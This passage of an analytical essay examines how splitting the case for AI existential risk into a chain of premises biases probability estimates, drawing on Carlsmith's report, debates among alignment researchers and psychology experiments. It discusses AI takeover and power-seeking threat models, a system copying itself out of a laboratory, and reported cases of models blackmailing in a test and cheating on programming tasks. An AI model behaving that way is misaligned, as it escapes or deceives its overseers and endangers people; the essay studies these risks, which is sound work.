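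The 36% also comes from multiplying a long chain of probabilities, so the usual objections apply to it. Developers copy each other's methods, and a safety technique that works for one will probably work for many. The first developer to build a powerful and safe system might also use it to stop the others, in which case humanity wouldn't need twenty separate successes.

Carlsmith objected that the question of how likely a near-optimal future is was too broad, because it would also cover people misusing aligned systems, mediocre outcomes without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and said his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland replied that a forecaster can ask which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without asking whether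 they are close to ideal.

That narrower question avoids most of Carlsmith's objection, but it still differs from his question about the period up to 2070. Humanity could reach 2070 without a catastrophe and without a stable state, just as countries have so far avoided a nuclear war without making one impossible. Someone who sees a 40% chance of a stable state by 2070 therefore need not put the risk of catastrophe by then at 60%.

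### Two dozen changes

An online dialogue between two invented characters turns the multiple-stage fallacy against the pessimists. Doomimir, the pessimist, divides the future into two periods. In the first, AI systems are weaker than humans, and developers can correct the ones that misbehave. In the second, the systems are stronger and developers can no longer correct them, so alignment has to work on the first try. Doomimir thinks this holds whether the transition takes a day or a decade.

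Simplicia, who is more hopeful, answers that trained networks tend to generalise to new cases. She points out that engineers on land can build machines that work in an aeroplane or a submarine. Doomimir asks whether the machines would also work inside the sun. He supposes that two dozen things change between the two periods and that developers prepare for three-quarters of them. He says that some of their solutions will fail on the first try and that they will have no solutions for the other six changes.

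Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the true chance that alignment survives the transition is 90%, and someone splits the transition into 24 steps, one for each change. Assigning 95% to each step sounds confident, but it gives an overall chance of only about 29% (0.95^24). To get back to 90%, the person would have to assign about 99.6% to each step (0.9^(1/24) ≈ 0.996), which few people would be willing to do 24 times.

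She adds that programs now make pictures people enjoy, though the same reasoning could have "proved" that none ever would. A program has to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go well together, and it would have seemed unlikely to get all of these right, but the problems weren't independent. Doomimir calls her question stupid without answering it, and Simplicia ends the dialogue by putting it to the audience.

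One of several readers who replied objected that nobody had solved image generation on the first try. The early programs made very strange pictures, and developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does little harm. This answers the example well, since Doomimir's argument is about a failure that nobody gets to correct. But it doesn't explain how Doomimir arrived at two dozen changes, or at a probability for each.

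Another reader thought the bigger mistake was to treat the steps as independent. If the sweets in a jar are equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the chance of drawing 100 blue ones in a row is 1/3, because after the first blue sweet the other 99 are certain. Treating the draws as independent would mean multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times, which gives a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

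The 24 changes could have a common cause of this kind, though a weaker one. Suppose there is an even chance that training has given a system the goals its developers intended. If it has, the system copes with each change 99.9% of the time, and if not, 90% of the time. The chance that it copes with any one change, taken alone, is then about 95%, and multiplying that figure 24 times gives 29%. But the correct answer is

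0.5 × 0.999^24 + 0.5 × 0.9^24 ≈ 0.5 × 97.6% + 0.5 × 8.0% ≈ 53%.

A system that has coped with the first ten changes probably has the intended goals, so it will probably cope with the eleventh too.

One reader's reply gave a reason to expect such a common cause. Adjusting a network on one example also shifts its behaviour on similar examples, and a system that gets most of its abilities by imitating people also picks up much of their ordinary restraint. The same reader thought imitation limits a system to roughly human abilities. If so, this reason for hope weakens as developers find other ways to make systems more capable, which is when Doomimir expects trouble to start.

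Another reader questioned whether the second period has to arrive. If people keep improving their means of controlling AI, a system that could have killed everyone today might be harmless in the better-defended world where it is eventually built. Humanity could then survive without ever facing Doomimir's test. If there were a 30% chance that the test never comes, and his 29% chance of survival applied if it does, the total chance of survival would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29, or about 50%. The same reader thought that controlling superhuman systems might be no more feasible than aligning them, so 30% may be too high.

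### When a list of failures is evidence

By De Morgan's law, a pessimist who underrates each of the 24 requirements for success also overrates each of 24 ways to fail. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the same error in arguments that add up many routes to an outcome. But a list of possible failures can still be good evidence that alignment is hard.

A newly noticed problem is evidence if the estimator hadn't already allowed for it. Suppose someone gives alignment a 90% chance of surviving the transition, then learns that a more capable system could tell a safety test from real use. If they had never considered this, and think there is a 20% chance that it ruins an otherwise successful attempt, they should lower their figure to 72%. But if their original 10% chance of failure already covered problems they couldn't name, it included part of this risk, and taking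 off the full 20% counts that part twice.

We can learn very little from the number of items on the list alone. "The system is more intelligent", "the system makes longer plans" and "the system understands people better" could be three changes or one, depending on how the writer divides them. A change should get its own survival probability well below 100% only if it could make an alignment attempt fail after the attempt had survived the others. A pessimist who can't explain how the seventeenth change could cause such a failure should put its survival probability close to 100%, just as an optimist should assign a probability close to 100% to a step towards catastrophe that has no plausible way to fail.

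The developers' record can help in judging the changes that nobody has listed. One reply to the dialogue considered a team that notices and fixes three problems, one after another. Those repairs are evidence that the team finds problems only after they occur, so it is less likely to prevent a fourth. There is more reason for hope about large problems if the team has repeatedly prevented small ones, or if the system never had small ones.

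Premise 3 contains a long survival chain of its own. Practical alignment covers every input a system will receive, so one bad response disqualifies the system. If a system receives a million inputs and has an independent 99.999% chance of behaving well on each, its chance of behaving well on all of them is about 1 in 22,000. Having many users doesn't justify putting the chance of alignment that low, because most inputs resemble one another, and a system that handles the first hundred thousand safely will probably handle similar ones safely too. Separate estimates make sense for inputs that differ in a way that matters, such as the first one that offers the system a real chance to escape human control.

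## What an undivided estimate can hide

An estimator who worries that a chain of premises will mislead can instead give one probability for the whole claim. Carlsmith warns in his power-seeking report that someone who reduces an argument to very few premises, or forecasts its conclusion directly, can lose sight of how many things the conclusion requires. He adds in a footnote that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes really do need many things to happen.

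Carlsmith also had more general doubts about his subject. The picture of power-seeking AI struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of this kind usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also noted that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were worried about it. He tried, hazily, to allow for both doubts in his six probabilities.

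A general doubt like this is easier to handle in an undivided estimate. If the doubt should cut the estimated risk by a tenth, someone who estimates the risk directly takes off a tenth once. Taking a tenth off each of six premises would instead cut the risk by about 47%, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53. Carlsmith doesn't say how he spread his doubts over the premises, so readers can't tell whether he counted them more than once. An undivided estimate avoids that mistake, but readers can't see whether the estimator has thought about everything the claim requires.

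### What 95% certainty requires

We can check an undivided estimate without replacing it. If a claim X can't be true unless S is true, then

P(X) ≤ P(S),

because every future in which X is true is also one in which S is true. Suppose someone is 95% sure of a strong misalignment premise, that the first APS systems to operate in the outside world will seek power in ways nobody intended. That seems to require three things:

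- training leaves the systems with objectives their developers didn't intend;
- those objectives give the systems reason to seek power in situations they actually meet;
- developers deploy the systems anyway, because tests missed the fault or because they accepted the risk.

If all three sub-steps are necessary, someone who gives the premise 95% has to be at least 95% sure of each sub-step, and also at least 95% sure that all three are true together. By the chain rule, the conditional probabilities of the sub-steps then have to multiply to at least 95%, so their geometric mean has to be at least 0.95^(1/3), or about 98.3%. Conditional probabilities of 97%, 96% and 95% are all high, but they allow at most 88.5% for the premise.

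An estimator who fails this test has given inconsistent probabilities, but the test doesn't show which one to change. Their probabilities for the sub-steps may be too low, or the 95% may be too high because they didn't consider whether developers would notice the fault.

Missed routes loosen the bound. A system might copy itself out of a laboratory, for example, and then the premise could be true although nobody deployed anything. Let r be the chance that the premise is true if at least one sub-step is false. Then

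P(X) ≤ P(all three) + r × (1 − P(all three)),

and rearranging gives

P(all three) ≥ (P(X) − r) / (1 − r).

The table applies this to someone who is 95% sure of the premise.

| Chance of the premise if a sub-step is false (r) | Lowest possible chance that all three are true | Lowest possible average for each sub-step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 96.5% |
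| 80% | 75% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 50% | 79.4% |

The bound loosens slowly as the premise becomes more likely to be true without all three sub-steps. Even if the premise would still have a 50% chance of being true when a sub-step is false, a person who is 95% sure of the premise has to be at least 90% sure that all three sub-steps are true. They can be much less sure of the sub-steps only if they think the premise would very probably be true without them. In that case their confidence rests on something other than the three sub-steps, and we can ask them what it is.

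### The 2021 exchange

In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger started his objection from the undivided claim. He thought the world looked like one in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe by 2070 unless something surprising happens, whereas Carlsmith's 5% meant 95% confidence that there would be no such catastrophe. Bensinger asked what evidence could raise the figure if the present evidence couldn't, and what the world would look like if the catastrophe were on its way. He thought a careful study of a true claim shouldn't end in 94% confidence that it is false unless the method was flawed, and his first guess at the flaw was the multiple-stage fallacy.

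He saw an obvious answer himself. If an urn holds equal numbers of balls in seventeen colours, a person who has studied it for years should still be 94% sure that they won't draw a magenta one.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed Bensinger's claim that 5% and 95% are equally bold. He wrote that most events as specific as humans building an AI that outmanoeuvres them and permanently takes their power never happen. In his view, people take this one seriously only because of a particular argument, so they have to ask how likely that argument is to be right, and it depends on several claims all being true. The coherence test supports him. Six premises that average about 61% have a joint probability of 5%, but they would have to average 99.1% for a joint probability of 95%. Christiano also thought that some steps deserve very high probabilities, including the incentive to build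 powerful AI.

Rohin Shah, another researcher, asked what else we would see if catastrophe were likely. If intelligent agents strongly tended to seek power, he would expect people to seek it more than they do. Parents would attach conditions to nearly every inheritance to advance their own aims after death, and people would take holidays only so that they could go back to earning money. If humans were too bad at coordination to prevent a disaster, there would probably have been a nuclear war by now, and aeroplanes would crash more often. This is weak evidence about AI, since people may have instincts for restraint that a trained system lacks. But Shah had to split the claim to find any evidence, because inheritances bear on power-seeking while aeroplane crashes bear on coordination.

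Carlsmith said his estimate would rise if his reasons for hope came to seem less plausible. It would also rise if a body of experts as well established as climate scientists, using equally good models, agreed on a higher figure, or if people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead gave a higher figure. He didn't accept that assigning a low probability to something true always points to a bad method. If Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, we should doubt his next one, even if it turns out to be right.

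When another reader pressed Bensinger for a number, he put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems that match top scientists in two unrelated hard sciences are about as opaque as the best models of 2020, and if nothing has already overturned the world order. He thought both conditions probable but had no equally stable figure for the unconditional risk. So even he split his claim when he tried to state it exactly. If, for example, the first condition has a 90% chance, and the second has a 90% chance given the first, his estimate implies an unconditional risk of at least 77%.

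Bensinger also suspected that some people privately start at 25% or 70%, fear looking like cranks, and then look for a way to justify something between 1% and 10%. He didn't claim to know that Carlsmith had done this. Another commenter thought each camp was biased toward its own answer, since low figures protect a reputation and people who choose to work on AI safety tend to be worried already. Either bias can shift a single overall estimate without readers being able to tell, whereas in a chain it has to shift the estimates for particular premises, where a reader has some chance of noticing it.

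Ben Pace doubted the method for a different reason. He compared the power-seeking report with the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. As Pace described it, Bostrom takes one simple argument and examines it from many sides until he finds something surprising, sometimes something that overturns the argument. Pace feared that a six-step chain of probabilities does the opposite, because it lumps together parts of different worldviews without checking whether any one of them is consistent. He thought Carlsmith had taken on a harder task than Bostrom ever had, and had given up the tools of deductive argument that would have caught his mistakes. Pace looked for examples of great work done in Carlsmith's way and couldn't think of any. (Kaufman had asked for examples of the method, good or bad, in 2016.)

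Gregory Lewis, the geopolitical forecaster who uses short chains to bring down exaggerated estimates of dramatic events, answered that the method may improve accuracy even if it doesn't produce insight. This is a good reason to split a claim if people tend to overestimate it. But whether people overestimate the risk from AI is the question in dispute, and Bensinger thought the public figures were too low.

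Carlsmith told Pace that his aim was humbler than Bostrom's. He wanted to assess an existing argument on which people were already spending a lot of money and effort, in enough detail for others to say where they disagreed. He thought *Superintelligence* could also be read as a chain: superintelligence arrives eventually, its abilities may grow very fast, fast growth would probably give one system a decisive advantage, alignment is tricky, and misaligned systems seek power. Carlsmith noted that Bostrom put no probabilities on these steps, so readers can't tell how likely Bostrom thought the catastrophe was. He also didn't think consistency was much of a test, because "Bob has always been wrong before, but he'll be right this time" is a perfectly consistent claim.

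Carlsmith expected the real disagreement to be about the premises and about scenarios they don't cover. Soares's later figures for premises 3 and 5 support this. They differ from Carlsmith's, and someone who objected only to multiplying the probabilities would have had no reason to change them.

Pace accepted that he had overestimated how much weight Carlsmith put on the exact figures. He had also asked where Carlsmith's mind had changed most during the work, and Carlsmith's answer is some evidence against Pace's doubt about insight. Carlsmith had come to see how many jobs might go to specialised or limited systems, which matters for premise 2. He had realised that he used to picture alignment as giving AI systems objectives that would be safe at any level of ability, which is more than practical alignment requires. He had also come to see the danger of companies racing each other to cut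 safety as an empirical question about the industry, which an abstract model couldn't settle. He seems to have learned these things by working through the parts of the argument, and probably not by multiplying their probabilities.

### One reason instead of a list

The pessimists' best answer to the coherence test is that their confidence in the separate steps comes from a shared reason. It would be odd to be 98% sure of three unrelated things, but one reason can support all three. Christiano allowed for this in the forum discussion, saying that a different argument might explain "in one stroke" why several of the steps happen, in which case it would be more productive to discuss that argument.

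In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares warns that the background claims he lists aren't meant as one large conjunctive argument. He compares hoping that alignment won't be very hard to a programmer hoping their code won't have bugs. A programmer can be nearly certain that a large untested program has a bug without being able to say where it is. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky also work, gives another general reason in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He says their pessimism comes from years of searching hard for a solution without finding one.

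Yudkowsky objects to chains in general, not only to those whose estimates he thinks are too low. He says he has never used this style of reasoning, and Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology" that people shouldn't attempt, since even Silver couldn't make it work. In a dialogue that Bensinger quoted on the forum, Yudkowsky accepts that listing possible failures is a sensible way to prepare for them, but he objects to putting an informal probability on each. He also doesn't think people can fix the method by raising their figures to allow for the bias. Harms is less strict and agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good.

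Another passage Bensinger quoted, about the physicist Enrico Fermi, shows more clearly what Yudkowsky would do instead. Fermi had called it a "remote possibility", meaning about 10%, that splitting uranium would release neutrons, which would make a nuclear chain reaction possible. Yudkowsky saw no physical reason for so low a figure. He thought Fermi should have taken the physics at face value, because existing knowledge already pointed to a chain reaction and only some unknown fact would have prevented one. The example shows that lowering an estimate out of caution can be a mistake. But Yudkowsky chose it knowing that a chain reaction had proved possible, and nobody in 2021 had a theory of what objectives training produces that was as well tested as the physics of the 1930s.

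Refusing to multiply doesn't exempt anyone from the coherence test, which concerns what an estimate implies and not how the estimator reached it. Suppose the misalignment premise has a 98% chance of being true if some general reason for pessimism is correct, and a 40% chance if it isn't. A person who is 95% sure of the premise then has to be about 95% sure of the general reason, because

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 95%.

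The general reason explains how the sub-steps can all be nearly certain without coincidence. But the reason must itself be nearly certain, unless the premise would be very likely even without it.

A general reason can also depend on several separate claims. Yudkowsky often argues, for example, that letting people correct or switch off a system goes against the nature of a capable planner. A reader of Soares's review tried to reconstruct the argument as a series of steps. First, someone has to build an AI capable of stopping every other dangerous AI. Any system that capable has to search for plans that reach its goal reliably despite obstacles. Such a system will treat attempts to change its goal as obstacles, and Yudkowsky can't see how to train one that doesn't. If the leading developers notice this and halt, a less careful rival goes ahead. A person could doubt any one of these claims while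 accepting the others.

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, states its thesis as a single claim, but a review in Lawfare found that the thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If the thesis needs a pessimistic answer to all three, a reader who is 95% sure of it has to be 98.3% sure of each answer on average.

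### What would lower the estimate

Anyone who gives a probability for each step also shows where new evidence could change their mind. With an undivided estimate, we have to ask where that is. The first comment under Soares's review comes close to asking. The commenter wanted to hear more about inner alignment, which means getting a system to adopt the objective its developers trained it on instead of another that happened to score well in training. They found the pessimists' picture plausible but couldn't see how anyone could be more than 95% sure of it. The pessimists' reasons for expecting inner misalignment often seemed to them only to push the intuition back a step. The commenter also doubted that anyone could hold confident beliefs "either way" about systems that nobody yet knew how to build.

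That last point also counts against confident optimism, but it is a fair challenge to the 95% estimate. Two replies to the comment show why an undivided estimate is hard to test. One reader said inner alignment was the wrong thing to argue about, because the optimists were badly wrong about two bigger problems: choosing a safe objective and getting the world to coordinate. Another pointed out that uncertainty about inner alignment weakens only the disaster scenarios that depend on it.

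Both replies may be right, since a claim can have several independent supports. But each support should then affect the estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that inner misalignment is enough to make the premise true, and an independent 80% chance that the other problems are enough. Their estimate for the premise is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 92%. If new research convinced them that inner alignment was easy, they should come down to 80%. If they stayed at 92%, the argument about inner alignment was never one of their reasons, and critics could have spent years answering it without changing the estimate.

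Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, take this criticism further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book neither sets out its premises clearly nor offers a theory that data could refute. The book's online supplement presents bad behaviour by AI models, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks, as what the book's theory predicts. But Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as very weak evidence, because developers trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour, such as a colleague bringing home-made biscuits to the office.

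Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably discount friendliness if they would expect it whether or not the premise is true. But they can't count bad behaviour as evidence for the premise and give its absence no weight. Suppose someone is 95% sure of the misalignment premise, and thinks today's models would have a 90% chance of showing serious misbehaviour if it is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Seeing misbehaviour should raise their estimate to about 97%, while finding none after a proper search should lower it to about 79%. The fall is much larger than the rise because they expected to see misbehaviour.

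Harms says he sees plenty of misbehaviour, but that he wouldn't believe language models were aligned even if everything seemed fine, because human values are complex and fragile. That is coherent if he means he would still think misalignment more likely than not, as the person at 79% does, but not if he means that misbehaviour supports his estimate while its absence would leave the estimate unchanged.

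There may be good reasons to give a clean record little weight. For example, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing it directly, so developers had not yet faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. A pessimist who relies on this argument has named a better test, which is how systems behave once people can no longer check their work directly. If they would dismiss good results from that test too, they should say what evidence they would accept.

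Soares named some ways the argument could fail when Carlsmith asked him about particular parts of it. One was that AGI might arrive after 2070. He also agreed that the best known plan would be to build a rigid system, one that follows fixed routines as an insect does, if such a system could design the technology needed to prevent a catastrophe, though he didn't expect this to work. He granted that an AI disaster that killed 50 million people might shock the world into responding, but he thought such a limited disaster unlikely. Most of his remaining hope lay in some surprise he hadn't thought of.

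## What experiments and forecasts show about splitting

Yudkowsky and Soares say that splitting a claim makes people's estimates of its probability too low, and Carlsmith says that leaving it whole can make them too high. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1970s, mostly with coloured marbles, medical cases and quiz questions. The direction of the error depends on whether all the parts must happen or any one of them is enough.

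### Guessing the total of a chain

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between bets. One bet won if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another won if they drew a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most people preferred the second bet, although it wins less often (0.9^7 is about 48%). Most also preferred the 50% bet to one that won if they drew at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, which happens about 52% of the time.

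Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explained such mistakes by anchoring. People start from the 90% or 10% they are given and don't adjust far enough from it. This supports Carlsmith's warning, because someone who looks over a chain of likely steps and guesses their combined probability will tend to guess too high. Multiplying the probabilities corrects the error.

But Bar-Hillel's subjects knew how many marbles were red. Someone estimating AI risk has to estimate the probability of each step, and those estimates may be wrong. Suppose the evidence supports 90% for each of seven steps, but an overly cautious estimator gives each 75%. Multiplying gives 13%, 35 points below the correct 48%. A careless guess of 60% for the whole chain would be only 12 points off. The experiment shows that people combine known probabilities badly, but it doesn't show whether they should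 trust the result of multiplying uncertain estimates.

Anchoring also makes it less useful to guess the overall probability directly, which is a common check. A person who guesses after writing down six probabilities will probably stay too close to those figures, or too close to their product if they have already multiplied them. The guess is therefore not an independent estimate of the whole.

### Listing the alternatives

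Splitting has the opposite effect when any one of the parts is enough for the event to happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event seems more likely. In an example of what psychologists call unpacking, people give "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death from an accident".

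In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the idea by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The short list's "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the three added diagnoses and the longer list's "none of the above" combined, so the probabilities should have been equal. On average, doctors gave 50% to "none of the above" on the short list and a total of 69% to the equivalent options on the longer one. They gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the longer one.

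In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes, such as dying in hospital or living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each average was also higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature, so the separate estimates in this experiment were too high.

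The ways a catastrophe could happen outside Carlsmith's six premises form a list of this kind. He gives them a percentage point or two in total, without estimating each one, and the Stanford result suggests that this figure may be too low. The doctors' odds on the unlisted diagnoses rose from even to about 2.2 to 1 when they saw some of those diagnoses named. The same change in odds would raise Carlsmith's one or two points to roughly two to four, and his total would still be below 10%.

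*Fault trees*, a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, found a similar neglect of whatever a list leaves out. A fault tree sorts the things that can go wrong with a system into branches. In one experiment, mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among causes such as the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems". Another group saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. They should have moved the missing cases to "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to the omission. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) also describes people moving only part of the missing probability. Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches.

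Unpacking can also lower an estimate of AI risk. An estimator who lists five ways premise 3 could be false, and no ways it could be true, will probably give it too low a probability. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. For premise 3, that would mean listing both the ways practical alignment might prove manageable and the ways a dangerous system might get past its developers.

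When there are only two possibilities, the average judgements often add up to about 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that the heart patient would survive his stay in hospital, and another for the chance that he would die. The answers averaged 78% and 21%. So these students were not simply raising the probability of whatever they were asked about, or lowering it out of scepticism.

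Totals can also be too low. In one experiment, some people judged how likely alcohol was to freeze at a lower temperature than petrol, others judged the reverse, and the average answers added up to less than 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues report totals both above and below the correct value in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Totals below 100% are the kind of error that Carlsmith's positively worded version could expose.

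### The pull towards an even split

Both chains and lists are open to another bias. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) found that people's probability estimates are biased towards giving every option an equal share, and that the wording of a question affects which options they consider. If asked whether next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, people tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, and their estimates shift towards 1/2. If asked which day will be the hottest and how likely it is to be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days, and their estimates shift towards 1/7.

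In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated the work with 603 Americans. They called the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), by Fox and Robert Clemen, treats the same bias as a problem for professional analysts, who usually choose the list of events that experts assess.

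This gives Soares's 1 in 2^n argument a plausible mechanism. Each premise in a chain is a yes-or-no question, so each probability drifts towards 1/2. The table shows what the result would be for Carlsmith's argument if people knew nothing and divided their belief evenly.

| Form of the question | Options | Probability of all six premises on an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Are all six premises true? | 2 | 50% |
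| Which premise is the first to fail, if any? | 7 | 14% |
| Is each premise true, given the earlier ones? | 2, six times over | 1.6% |

All the rows concern the same event. An undivided estimate can therefore have the same bias as a chain, except that it starts from 50% and the chain starts from 1.6%. Nobody answers the AI question from complete ignorance, and the experiments don't show how far experts would drift toward these starting points. But an estimator could ask the question in both the second and third forms, and look for an explanation if the answers differ widely.

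The second form also avoids conditional probabilities, which have problems of their own. Fox and Jonathan Levav found in *Partition-Edit-Count* that irrelevant information, small changes of wording and the way events were grouped all affected people's conditional probabilities. They think people often list the possible events, cross out those that the condition excludes, and count what is left. That works for dice, but premise 4 is about what deployed systems would do if alignment were hard, and crossing out the worlds in which it is easy doesn't show how dangerous the remaining ones are.

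### Whether splitting improves accuracy

A change in an estimate is an improvement only if the new figure is closer to the truth, so the most useful experiments have questions with known answers. Don Kleinmuntz and colleagues ran two in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. The students answered some questions directly. For others, they gave probabilities that depended on a related event, and the researchers combined them. If B is the related event, the formula is

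P(X) = P(B) × P(X|B) + P(not B) × P(X|not B).

The researchers scored accuracy with a quadratic rule, which squares the distance between a probability and the truth. Someone who gives 80% to a true statement has an error of 0.2² = 0.04, and someone who gives it 30% has an error of 0.7² = 0.49. The split estimates were more accurate than the direct ones and more consistent when students answered the questionnaire again.

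This is good evidence for a different kind of split from Carlsmith's. The students estimated X both with B and without it, so their method includes the routes to X that a chain leaves out.

The researchers thought their method worked partly because it made answers less extreme. A weighted average always lies between its two inputs. Multiplying several probabilities below 100%, however, gives a result lower than any of them, which can make an already low answer more extreme.

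The other benefit they suggested was less random error. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, had modeled mathematically how the random error in a split estimate depends on its parts. A simple calculation shows why the kind of split matters. Suppose each probability estimate is typically off by 10 points, in either direction and independently of the others. The average of two such estimates is typically off by about 7 points. If a 40% claim is estimated by multiplying two equal steps, the product is off by about 9 points, and with eight equal steps it is off by about 13. Only the longer chain has more random error than a direct estimate. These errors don't lower the product on average, so they can't be what the critics are complaining about.

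Most other research on splitting concerns quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong describe earlier work which concluded that splitting is especially effective when people are very unsure of the value they are estimating. Someone who doesn't know how many piano tuners work in a city can multiply the number of pianos by the number of tunings each needs, and so on. If one factor is too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel. Errors in probabilities can also cancel, but a reluctance to go near 100% pushes the estimate for every probable step down.

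*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, reports hardly any tests of the method Carlsmith used. It quotes a 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how few experiments had compared split forecasts with direct ones. In two studies that made the comparison, forecasters did better when they separately estimated the trend and seasonal pattern in a series of figures, or the effects of several special events. They also warn that splitting can reduce accuracy if the smaller questions are less familiar than the original one, or if there are so many that people get tired. Premises about how future AI systems will behave are unfamiliar, though the undivided question is too.

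### The reviewers' products and their overall figures

Some evidence comes from AI risk estimates. A public spreadsheet lists the probabilities that twelve reviewers of the power-seeking report gave to its six premises, and their overall probabilities of catastrophe by 2070. According to its heading, the overall figures don't necessarily come from the premises, so we can multiply each reviewer's six probabilities and compare the product with their overall figure.

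Nine reviewers gave all six answers and an overall figure, and for eight of them the product of the answers almost exactly matches the overall figure. One reviewer's answers multiply to 3.52%, for example, and their overall figure is 3.5%. Another's multiply to about 0.00002%, which is also their overall figure. Nobody guesses 0.00002% directly, so that reviewer must have multiplied the answers, and most of the others probably did too. The agreement therefore doesn't show that splitting left the reviewers' beliefs unchanged.

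The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, whose six answers multiply to 44% but whose overall figure is 65%, about 1.5 times as high. That gap is slightly wider than the one between direct and multiplied answers in Froolow's survey, and much wider than the one between Soares's two totals. The spreadsheet lists worries about the multiple-stage fallacy among Kokotajlo's objections, along with an argument for giving some weight to pessimists' views. Part of the gap may also come from catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

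These comparisons all go in the direction the critics predict, but the differences are small compared with the disagreements between people. Thorstad gave the misalignment premise 0.1%, and one anonymous reviewer gave it 80%. The ten reviewers who estimated it in the same form as Carlsmith averaged 50%, which is what an even split would give, but only one answered 50%. The nine products range from 0.00002% to 44%, so the six-premise layout did not push everyone towards Soares's 1.6%.

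### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people it had chosen for their records of accurate forecasting, about the same premises. Twenty-one of them answered separately in September 2022, ten with AI expertise and eleven without. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The table shows the medians of those final forecasts beside Carlsmith's original figures.

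| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. The misalignment premise | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
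| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure for all six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about alignment. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were far more hopeful about the later premises, especially premise 5. Replacing their figures for premises 5 and 6 with Carlsmith's raises their overall product from 0.2% to 4%. The way they estimated the misalignment premise therefore doesn't explain their low total.

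A reluctance to give extreme answers doesn't explain it either, since individual superforecasters gave some premises 100% and others 0.1% or less. A low figure for premise 5 could come from poor conditioning or from a considered belief that governments would act in time, and we can't tell which from the numbers.

The fivefold gap between the 0.2% product and the 1% overall figure may come from multiplying medians, rather than from splitting making the estimate too low. Suppose three people estimate a chain of two steps. One gives 80% and 10%, another gives 10% and 80%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the people's own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median product is 8%, eight times higher, even though all three multiplied correctly.

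The September 2022 answers strengthen this suspicion because the gap was in the opposite direction. The medians for the premises multiplied to 0.9%, while the median overall estimate was 0.3%. It would be strange if splitting had raised the estimate in one round and lowered it in the next.

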